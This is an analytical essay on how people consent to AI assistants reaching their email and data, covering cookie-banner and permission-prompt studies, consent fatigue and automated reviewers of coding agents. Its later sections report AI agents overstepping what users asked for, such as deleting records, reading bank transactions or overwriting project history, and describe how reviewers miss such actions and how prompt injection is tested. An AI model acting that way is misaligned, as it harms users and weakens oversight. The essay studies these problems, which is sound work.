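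The comparison with banks is weakest on motive. Banks earned overdraft fees mostly from customers' mistakes, and they lost money when customers understood the product. An AI company does better if people find the feature useful, and a subscriber who regrets linking an inbox can cancel. Google also says Personal Intelligence answers a top user request. Google's interests and the user's diverge more over training and human review, which help Google whether or not a particular user benefits. We should therefore expect AI companies to push harder for these permissions than the feature would justify, but probably not as hard as banks pushed overdrafts.

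Google, unlike the banks, chose the "off" setting itself. We can't tell from that choice alone whether Google is content for many people to leave it off, or whether it chose "off" to reassure users and regulators while giving up little, since it can still invite everyone to turn it on.

### What the cookie-banner experiments measured

The closest measurements of how much design affects people's choices come from cookie banners. Cookies are small files that let websites and advertisers recognize a browser, and websites in Europe generally have to ask before using them for tracking. Researchers have varied how websites ask and counted how many people agree.

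Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they visited during normal browsing. Each person saw each of the eight pop-up designs four times. Removing the "Reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points, while listing the separate purposes or companies there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. In 93% of interactions, people didn't go past the first page. The group was small, young and mostly students, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their exact size.

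The three field experiments in *(Un)informed Consent* were much larger, with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. In the first, 37.1% of visitors interacted with a notice in the bottom-left corner of the screen, compared with 2.9% for a bar across the top. In the second, among visitors who submitted an answer, 83.55% of those shown category boxes that were already ticked accepted everything, compared with 0.16% of those shown empty boxes. The researchers checked this against about three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies such notices to some 2,000 websites. In those records, 98.84% accepted with ticked boxes and 5.59% with empty ones.

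These percentages leave out everyone who ignored the notice. Among all visitors, the ticked boxes led about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users to accept everything, so the effect was far smaller than 83 points, though still the largest of any design in the study.

*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) is the best test so far of everyday behavior. It recruited 563 people in the United States and showed them six cookie banner designs at random, first on 20 assigned websites and then during a week of ordinary browsing. During ordinary browsing, people accepted all cookies in 61% of their choices when the banner was neutral. Hiding "Reject all" behind a settings page cut rejections by 9.4 percentage points, but acceptance rose by only 5.4 points because some people closed the banner or picked particular cookies instead. On the assigned websites, rejections fell by 17.8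 points and acceptance rose by 8.3. Changing the order or color of the buttons moved acceptance by less than 4 points.

The table shows how far each change moved acceptance.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *(Un)informed Consent* | 2,619 visitors who submitted an answer | Boxes ticked in advance instead of left empty | From 0.16% to 83.55% |
| Nouwens and colleagues | 40 | "Reject all" taken off the first page | Up 22 to 23 points |
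| Nouwens and colleagues | 40 | Purposes or companies listed on the first page | Down 8 to 20 points |
| Farronato and colleagues, ordinary browsing | 563 | "Reject all" moved behind a settings page | Up 5.4 points |
| Farronato and colleagues, ordinary browsing | 563 | "Accept all" moved behind a settings page | Down 42.7 points |
| Farronato and colleagues, ordinary browsing | 563 | "Accept all" placed first | Up 3.8 points |

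The second-to-last row matters most for AI assistants. When people had to open a settings page to accept cookies, acceptance fell from 61% to under 20%. ChatGPT and Claude users face a similar obstacle when they have to find the list of apps in their settings, as Gemini users did before Google began inviting them from the home screen. If linking an inbox works like accepting cookies, moving the offer from the settings to the home screen does more than any choice of color or button order. In a May 2026 version of the paper, Farronato and colleagues concluded that this kind of friction outweighs people's preferences about sharing data.

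Design isn't the only reason people consent. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) found that most people in their first experiment agreed whatever the design, which suggests that they had already learned to click "yes" from years of seeing banners. In *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) found that a steering design can affect people's later choices, even on neutral banners. According to Farronato and colleagues, 83% of people in that study accepted cookies when nothing steered them.

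Accepting cookies also differs from linking an inbox. Refusing cookies usually has no downside, and most people just want the banner to go away. Linking an inbox brings a visible benefit and exposes far more private material, so people may think harder about it and be harder to steer.

### Steering techniques in AI products

*Cookiescanner* (2023) summarizes a widely used classification by Gray and colleagues, which sorts deceptive designs into nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Several techniques in these categories have counterparts in AI products, though not all of the counterparts are deceptive.

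Unequal buttons are the most familiar way to steer people past a setting that is off. Half of the 680 British websites that Nouwens and colleagues examined had no "Reject all" button. Google's card for Personal Intelligence does much better because it puts "Don't connect" beside "Connect all". Woodward promoted the single tap that connects Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search as part of a setup designed to be "simple and secure", and stressed that users decide exactly which apps to connect. Both descriptions are accurate, but connecting only some apps takes more taps than connecting them all. The results on detailed first pages suggest that people would link fewer apps if the card had a separate switch for each.

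In August 2025, Anthropic asked users to let it train on their chats, using a switch that was already on. Existing users had to respond to keep using Claude, and anyone who accepted the new terms without changing the switch agreed to training. The University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* therefore describes the change as requiring users to opt out manually. Leaving the switch on also let Anthropic keep a user's chats for much longer. Anthropic said the data would help make its models safer and better at tasks such as coding, and that users could change the setting at any time.

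This was formally a required choice, which Johnson and colleagues had recommended for privacy questions, but in practice it was closer to a pre-ticked box. Claude users who wanted to get back to work were much like people trying to clear a cookie notice, so a large share probably left the switch on. Anthropic has not published how many did. Someone who had read the request and wanted to refuse could do so with one extra tap, so the design was milder than one that hides the refusal on another page.

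Bundling combines something users want with something they may not want. Google's Keep activity requirement, for example, ties Gmail search to training and human review. Google says it filters personal data and does not train directly on the inbox, which reduces what people give up, but they still cannot accept the search and refuse the training. In the German experiment, more visitors accepted cookies when they had a single yes-or-no choice than when they could decide on each category, so asking about training separately would probably lower agreement to it too.

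The evidence on repeated asking is mixed. Farronato and colleagues showed banners at most every 10 minutes to half of their participants and at most every 60 minutes to the rest, and found no significant difference in what people chose. But each banner was about a new website, so nobody refused a request and then saw the same one again, as bank customers did. Google's home-screen invitation could resemble either case. Woodward did not explain how often it appears, or whether choosing "Don't connect" dismisses it permanently.

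A company can also make refusal look like a loss. Google told people who had already linked apps to Gemini that their links would stay on "with limited features" until they joined Personal Intelligence. The earlier links did little more than look things up, so people who refused seem to have kept roughly what they had. Even so, the word "limited" made refusing sound like a downgrade, as the banks' warnings about losing coverage did. Google had good reason to ask again, because the new feature combines data from several apps, which the earlier consent should not cover. But it could have asked while telling people that their existing links would work as before.

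Some people also expect a penalty for refusing when there is none. In a small survey attached to the German experiments, 28 of 94 people thought declining cookies would keep them off the website, although it would not have. A company can benefit from that belief without stating it. An AI company that doesn't want to benefit this way has to say, next to the button for refusing, what will still work.

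### When is an invitation manipulation?

AI companies can reasonably reply that telling people about a feature is not manipulation. If nobody hears about a setting, the people who would have wanted it miss out. When a European telecom company asked its customers for consent more clearly, more of them agreed. Most people in the United States accepted cookies even when Farronato and colleagues showed them a neutral banner. So a high opt-in rate does not prove that a company tricked anyone. Google's card, which has a visible option to refuse, is a real invitation.

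An opt-in rate, high or low, can't show by itself whether a company steered people, but a comparison can. The company could show some users its normal request and others a neutral version with equally prominent buttons, nothing switched on in advance and a separate question for each permission. If 400 of 1,000 people agree to the normal request and 380 of another 1,000 agree to the neutral one, the design accounts for about 20 agreements and the feature's appeal for nearly all of the rest. If only 150 agree to the neutral version, most of the 400 agreed because of how the company asked.

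The reasons people give for opting in can also help show whether a company steered them. An invitation works by telling people something true about the feature. Some overdraft customers instead agreed to avoid a fee that didn't exist, or to make the phone calls stop. A company could ask a sample of new users why they linked their inbox and what they thought would happen if they refused. It could then tell them plainly what they had agreed to and offer a one-tap way to undo it. Counting how many users later switch the feature off on their own is a weaker test, because inertia keeps people in careless choices as well as in defaults.

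How a company treats a refusal is easier to check from outside. Willis suggested that companies should either ask everyone only once or send the same marketing to people who have already agreed, since otherwise the only way to stop the requests is to say yes. Under a similar US tax rule, a tax preparer may ask a customer only once for permission to use their tax information for marketing. Anyone with a Gemini account could test Google's invitation against that standard by choosing "Don't connect" and seeing whether the invitation comes back.

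## Do people who turn access on understand what they agreed to?

People who turn access on usually understand only part of what they agreed to. When researchers had people look at an account-linking screen, more than 90% understood that it would give an app full access to their email, calendar or files, but in everyday use many people don't look at it. Far fewer know what an AI company does with their chats, and nobody can know in advance what a model might infer from ten years of email.

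### What a person would need to know

A person who links an inbox to an agent would need answers to five questions to agree knowingly.

| Question | Answer for a linked inbox | Can the user know it when agreeing? |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent reach? | Every message the user can open | Yes, though few people remember what an old inbox contains |
| When does it look? | Whenever the model judges that a request calls for it, and in some products on a schedule | Only the general rule |
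| What can it infer? | Possibly illness, money trouble, relationships or plans | No |
| Who else sees the result? | The AI company, sometimes its human reviewers, and courts that demand records | Only the kinds of recipient |
| What may change later? | The terms, the default settings and what the agent can do | No |

It is hard to foresee what an agent could infer from personal data because inferences can depend on combining several records. A pharmacy receipt, a weekly calendar entry at a clinic and an email asking a manager for time off could together point to an illness that none of them mentions. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models inferred sensitive facts about people from harmless-looking text with up to 85% accuracy.

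Users also can't foresee later changes, which the company may not have decided on yet. Until September 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed training on a user's chats only if that person had "explicitly opted in", according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). Someone who chose Claude for that reason in 2024 could not have foreseen that a year later Anthropic would show them a training switch that was already on. Anthropic did at least ask users about the change, whereas one person in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), a study of users' posts, reported that a ChatGPT policy update had turned data sharing back on after they had opted out. That is a single complaint, and the user may have been mistaken.

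Agents also make the first and fourth questions harder, because one request can set off a chain of actions across several services and other agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that without a clear limit, a single "yes" can lead to dealings with parties the person never meant to authorize.

### Who reads the permission screen?

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions before installation, and people could either accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and watched others install apps on their own phones in a lab study. Of 24 people in the lab study, 4 (17%) looked at the permissions. Another 10 knew about the list but didn't look at it, and the other 10 had never noticed it. Three people said they used to read the list but had stopped, which may be a sign of consent fatigue.

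People who read the list of permissions often misunderstood it. Each online respondent saw three permissions and picked what each one allowed. On average they got 21% of the questions right, and only 8 of 302 people got all three. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one, and 53% of answers included at least one correct choice. People tended to misjudge how much a permission allowed. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card, while 35% knew it let the app place calls.

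People understand newer account-linking screens much better, at least when they read them. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) showed about 100 people in the US permission requests from Zoom for access to Google Calendar, from Uber for Gmail and from the note-taking app Notability for Google Drive. Between 91% and 97% understood that the standard request would give the app full access.

More than 40% of respondents in Li and colleagues' survey leaned towards refusing each standard request. When Li and colleagues offered a narrower permission, such as one limited to Zoom meetings, that share fell from 42.5% to 12.0% for Zoom and by more than half for the other two apps. They designed the narrower system themselves, and no respondent was handing over a real inbox. Still, the answers suggest that people can weigh a request sensibly when it is specific and they attend to it.

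Attention probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Felt and colleagues watched people who were trying to install an app, while Li and colleagues asked people directly what a request meant. Someone linking Gmail to an assistant is more like the first group, since they want help with something and the permission screen delays them. Wording also matters. The Android label "Read phone state and identity" is much harder to interpret than a request to view and edit all of a person's calendar events.

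People may also forget having agreed. In a survey for *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021), 52% of 432 Google users remembered giving an outside app access to their account. The researchers checked 214 of these users' accounts and found at least one such app on 67% of them. The groups aren't identical, so the 15-point gap is only a rough sign of forgetting.

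Even a person who reads the linking screen carefully learns mainly what the assistant can access. Li and colleagues point out that once access is granted, an app can usually request data whenever its developer chooses, often without telling the user.

### Training, storage and memory

The service that holds the data, such as Gmail, writes the screen where people link their account. The AI company explains what it does with the data in its own terms and settings, which people know much less about.

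Few people read terms. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop, and 74% skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent 73 seconds on average on a text that takes about 30 minutes to read. They spent 51 seconds on the terms of service, which take 16 minutes to read. The terms included a clause giving the company the user's first-born child, as Sovern noted in a blog post. In a later NameDrop study, 83.4% of participants accepted terms that asked for a kidney or another body part, according to York University's *Service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022).

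Agreeing to those clauses is weak evidence that people didn't understand the policy, because someone who noticed one could safely assume that no court would enforce it. The reading times are better evidence, because someone who spends a minute on a policy is unlikely to learn how long the company keeps their data.

Surveys suggest that many people don't know what can happen to the data they share with chatbots. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least weekly in 2024. Most didn't know that companies could train models on their data or that they could opt out. In DuckDuckGo's June 2026 *Survey* of 1,944 US adults, 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena chats.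 DuckDuckGo markets a rival chatbot service as private, and its sample included people who don't use AI, so its exact figures warrant some caution.

People who see a setting may still not understand it. Kwesi and colleagues asked 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support to rate four of nine privacy controls each. Some of those who saw an opt-out from training wondered whether their words would train only their own chatbot or everyone's. Others thought local-only processing, which keeps the computation on the user's device, would let them continue a chat on another device. The study probably understates the confusion, because it excluded anyone who failed to pick the right definition of a control at least twice.

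A company's own description can add to the misunderstanding. ChatGPT's memory carries facts about a user from one chat to another. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) classified 7,051 additions to users' memories and found that ChatGPT had made 95% of them automatically, rather than at the user's request. Around the same time, OpenAI's help page told users that they were "in control of what ChatGPT remembers" and could teach it something new by saying it. Users can switch memory off, so the claim is defensible, but a reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT remembers only what they ask it to remember.

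Even people who work with agents can be unsure what they do. Some of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) felt they could see little of what agents did in the background, especially when several ran at once. In the accompanying survey, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. If practitioners approximate an informed public, most informed people might refuse such access. But their answers may reflect the agents they use at work, which seldom need a personal inbox.

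### The chats that turned up on Google

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users could opt in to making a conversation searchable on the web. They had to choose a chat to share and then tick a box labeled "Make this chat discoverable". Smaller text underneath read "allows it to be shown in web searches", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to Fresh Privacy Concerns, Removes Feature*.

The magazine *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's results. They included internal evaluations of job applicants, disclosures about mental health and confessions of crimes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare*.

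Nobody seems to have asked users what they thought the box meant. Someone sending a chat to a friend might have read "discoverable" as "the friend will be able to open it". The best evidence that users misunderstood is what they shared, since few people would want strangers to find their confessions through Google. Some users surely did mean to publish. Outsiders can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many people saw the box and left it empty.

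OpenAI at first defended the label as "sufficiently clear", according to a news report quoted in David's (2025) mailing-list post, *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*. On July 31, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced that it was withdrawing the feature because it gave people "too many opportunities" to share things by accident. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*, concluded that a substantial number of users had exposed private chats without meaning to.

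The opt-in default protected everyone who never used the sharing button, but a two-step opt-in with an accurate explanation was not enough to protect those who did. The explanation had to cover only one consequence, while linking an inbox to an AI agent has several.

### When control makes people disclose more

Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013), in *Misplaced Confidences*, argue that privacy settings can lead people to take more risk. The settings let people decide what information to release, but the harm comes from what others do with it afterwards, which people control much less. Feeling in control of the release can distract people from that later use, an effect they call the control paradox. They compare privacy settings to seat belts, which appear to save fewer lives than engineers would expect because people who wear them drive more recklessly.

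In the first of three experiments on students, 132 participants answered personal questions for profiles on a planned campus website. Half learned that the website would publish every profile, and the other half that it would publish a random 50%. The second group faced a lower risk of exposure but had less say over whether their profile appeared. That group answered 61.5% of the most intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

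The second experiment, with 200 students, repeated this result and varied who could see the website. Students disclosed less when faculty could see it too, but the drop was small and barely significant if publication was certain. Being certain of publication seemed to draw students' attention away from who could see the website.

Brandimarte and colleagues' third experiment is the closest to an opt-in default. They asked 134 students about stealing, lying and drug use for a study they planned to publish. Some students read that answering a question meant agreeing to have the answer published. Others had to tick an empty box before the researchers could publish their answers. Every student who saw a single box for all the answers ticked it. One group also saw boxes for their gender, age and country of birth, which would make them easier to identify, and everyone in it ticked those as well.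 Students with boxes to tick let the researchers publish more answers to sensitive questions than students without them, and those with a separate box for each question allowed the most.

The students had nothing more sensitive at stake than their answers to a campus survey, and making publication random is an odd way to reduce control. Some may simply have disliked not knowing whether their profile would appear. Brandimarte and colleagues did check that students in the second experiment felt less in control when publication was uncertain. The researchers also note that no objective standard exists for how much a person should disclose, so the experiments show that people respond to the wrong cues, not that they revealed too much.

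No other team appears to have published a direct replication of the experiments by Brandimarte and colleagues, and related work gives mixed support. *Order of Control and Perceived Control over Personal Information* (2020), a review of similar experiments, found that people generally disclose more when they feel more in control, although complicated settings can weaken that feeling. Masur and Ranzini repeated three well-known studies of disclosure on social networks, none of them by Brandimarte's team. About two-thirds of the original effects were again significant and in the same direction, but people who worried more about privacy disclosed more, the reverse of the expected link. This weakens Brandimarte and colleagues' explanation that control works partly by calming worries, but it doesn't refute their experimental results.

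Among the chatbot users in Kwesi and colleagues' study, 116 of 354 (33%) said that privacy controls, especially deletion, would let them share more honestly. But 121 doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 40 said both. These are answers about imagined chatbots, not observed behavior. Of the nine controls, the option to opt out of training scored lowest for how protected people felt, partly because it alerted them to a use of their chats that they hadn't considered.

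For a linked inbox, the risk is greatest when a company stresses the choices users have, as Google did with the choice of apps in Personal Intelligence. People reassured by this might connect more apps and think less about training and human review, where they have much less choice.

### Can better notices fix this?

The law professor Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that the usual approach, which he calls "privacy self-management", doesn't do enough to protect people. Under this approach, the law gives people information and choices and leaves them to look after their own interests. But people don't read notices, and if they do, they often lack the background to judge them. Even a careful, well-informed person would fail, because too many organizations hold data for anyone to manage each one separately, pieces of data that are harmless alone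 can reveal a great deal in combination, and much of the harm comes later from uses that nobody foresaw. Solove did not conclude that the law should simply override people's choices, since that would take away decisions that some of them want to make.

NameDrop's two documents would take about 46 minutes to read. Someone who connected an assistant to ten services with documents of that length would need nearly eight hours, and would have to reread them whenever the terms changed. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, asking people about each step as it comes up wouldn't solve this, because people have already learned from cookie banners to click without reading.

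Defenders of notices can answer that long documents are a bad test of whether notices work. A short notice that describes one consequence when it matters takes far less effort to understand, and there is some evidence that it works. The linking screens in Li and colleagues' survey were short, and nearly everyone understood them. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) tested a privacy panel in a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. Several participants said afterwards that it had made them more careful about what they typed, and one was surprised at how much they had been giving away. Comments from a handful of people after a study about privacy are weaker evidence than a lasting change in behavior.

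A short, well-timed notice can still fail. In *Gone in 15 Seconds* (2013), Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte warn that framing or a small distraction can cancel the effect of even a simple notice. The text under ChatGPT's checkbox was eight words long and appeared when the user was deciding. A blunter label, such as "Anyone can find this chat on Google", might have prevented many of the mistakes. Kwesi and colleagues similarly suggest that companies replace "local-only processing" with "Your conversations never leave your device".

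Notices therefore work best for facts the company already knows when it asks for access. "Linking Gmail lets reviewers read some of your chats" would fit on Google's card, and people would probably understand it. But a company can't tell people in advance what a model will infer from their mail or what its terms will be in two years, and Solove's argument holds for those unknowns.

This remaining uncertainty may also explain why people who say they value privacy often give it away. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) tested in an online field experiment whether such choices come from temptation or from not knowing the risks, and the results pointed to not knowing the risks. If so, better information should change some decisions, though perhaps not most. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes an earlier study in which many people underestimated what chatbots in group chats could read.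 Even users who knew usually kept using the chatbots because they found them useful.

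## Do permission prompts catch what the first consent missed?

Permission prompts catch some of what the first consent missed. When Anthropic planted one clearly dangerous request among a coding agent's ordinary ones, about one person in seven refused it. In a smaller experiment with everyday tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, people who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of the agent's overreach.

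In principle, a permission prompt can make up for a careless opt-in. Someone who linked a bank account without much thought can reconsider when the agent tries to read last month's transactions and a prompt asks about that specific action. But this helps little if the person has stopped reading prompts by then, and not at all if the agent can go ahead without showing one.

### How repetition dulls attention

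Habituation, the weakening of a response as the same stimulus recurs, is the most likely cause of consent fatigue, and it can start with requests from other software. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent request. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice lowered agreement slightly, although social psychologists had found the opposite elsewhere. People agreed more blindly the more the request looked like a software license agreement, the kind users must accept before installing a program. Böhme and Köpsell presume that years of such agreements had taught people to click "yes". If so, new users of an AI agent may approve even its first permission prompt out of habit.

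Böhme and Köpsell inferred the habit from what people responded to, while Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) observed such a habit develop in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps every weekday on their own Android phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions each app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked to delete their photos, record audio at any time, charge their credit card or sell their browsing data, and each student had passed a quiz on these rules.

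At the start, the students rejected 87% of the apps that broke the rules. After three weeks of fewer than five warnings a day, students who always saw the same style of warning rejected 55%. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning cut the odds of rejecting an app by almost 3%, which over about 70 warnings accounts for nearly the whole drop.

A second group of students saw warnings whose look kept changing, and they still rejected 76% of risky apps at the end. Nothing bad had happened to either group, so much of the difference between them must come from attention, rather than from the first group sensibly relaxing after installing risky apps without harm. A day or more without warnings also restored some of that attention. An AI agent at work gives users no such break, and it can produce as many prompts in an hour as the students saw in three weeks.

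### What users of a coding agent approve

The best data on prompts from AI agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. In manual mode, it asks before it edits most files, runs most commands or connects to the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users click by reflex. But when Claude asks users to approve a plan for a whole job, they reject 39% of the plans.

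A 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, someone who reads every prompt and refuses only those 10 approves 99%, while someone who approves without reading approves 100%. Someone who approves 97% has refused 30 requests, but we can't tell from the rate whether those include the dangerous ones.

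The contrast with plans is more informative, but it also has an innocent explanation. A programmer can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way, while a single command to list files gives them little to disagree with. So the 39% shows that users still exercise some judgment, but not that they should have refused more commands.

Many users have acted to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had at some point switched prompts off or told Claude not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Some of the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* may also have approved requests to get past the prompts. That study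 warns that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, and that companies shouldn't read it as growing trust.

Switching prompts off has risks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, had contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which also fall in the first group, the user did get a prompt but couldn't have judged the action from it. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains. The study counted only cases that went wrong, so it doesn't measure how often prompts work. It does show that inattention isn't the only obstacle, since even a careful reader would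 learn almost nothing from that request.

### One dangerous command per session

To measure whether people catch dangerous permission requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

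The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer that Anthropic's auto mode uses blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers allowed, and that the testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the reviewer both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
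|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the reviewer. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. They would have refused about 16 if they had been as likely to refuse those commands as all the others. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people tend to miss the same commands as the software.

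The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, but part of the drop could come from differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been careless from the start.

The 13.6% may not apply directly to people with a linked inbox. The testers weren't working on their own code and couldn't lose files or money through a mistake, so people working on their own projects would probably refuse more often. The tasks were coding, and a shell command is harder to read than a request to email a named person. Anthropic also sells the reviewer that won the comparison, and it published the study to justify making that reviewer the default. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being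 evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

Willison, who writes independently about AI tools, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he noted that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides some independent evidence from people with more at stake. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had proposed for shared software projects. As reviewers gained experience with agents' work, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines, even though the proposed changes were no smaller than before. Approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general drift towards leniency can't explain the result. Reviewers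 may have learned, correctly, that the agents were reliable, but checking less still makes them more likely to miss a problem when one occurs.

### Software takes over the approving

Anthropic responded to consent fatigue by no longer asking for permission in most cases. On August 14, 2026, auto mode, which it had introduced as an option, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the current version of Claude Code starts interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations whose accounts Anthropic has configured for US health privacy rules. The October extension to most Claude apps matters more for personal data, because people link their email to those apps. Anthropic says the figures it published in August apply only to Claude Code.

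This also changes the default, so people who never open their settings will get the new one. Anthropic handled part of the change well. Claude Code users on the personal paid plans who had already chosen another mode keep it, and Anthropic asks them only once whether they want to switch. That is the standard Willis proposed for companies that want to move people out of a default. But in manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a user who prefers to approve commands by hand may see that option many times a day.

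The reviewer sees what the user wrote and what the agent is about to do. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If the reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer's mistakes resemble the ones people make when they first opt in, in that a broad "yes" covers something the person never considered. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an early version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than Anthropic's own employees wanted. The reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change,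 and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic added at the time that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August study is consistent with this, but it suggests that few people review carefully for long.

Anthropic supplied three other pieces of evidence in August. One compares real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who stay with manual approval may be doing riskier work. The grades also came from an AI model.

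The other two are tests by outside companies. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer on invented misbehavior. The share the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the latest Claude models with no reviewer, so the result is mostly due to the models, and the test provides little evidence of what the reviewer adds.

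### Prompts about everyday tasks

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people who better represent users of email and travel assistants than command-line programmers do. In August 2026, 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day as it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans.

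The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks called for 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading the user's bank transactions. Every prompt described the action in plain language, without a recommendation. Yan compared three designs:

- **Approve everything.** People allowed or denied all 18 actions one by one.
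- **Automated review.** An AI model had judged beforehand which actions clearly fitted the task. It let 8 run and passed the other 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

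| | Approve everything | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved reading bank transactions when asked | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Approved reading private messages when asked | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |

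The people who wrote their own rules let the most overreach through. All three groups completed nearly all the actions the tasks required, so those who blocked more overreach weren't simply refusing everything.

In the automated-review group, the model flagged every case of overreach, but users still approved 46% of them. Flagging overreach protects users only if they then refuse it. Anthropic's reviewer does better in the company's own test largely because it blocks an action instead of asking the user.

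Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. One of the seven cases was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome, and between 84% and 100% of each group approved it. Of the other overreach, people approved 32% when every action needed their approval, 40% with automated review and 61% with standing rules. The order is the same as with the call included, and these other actions include publishing a post about the user's travels and permanently deleting a record.

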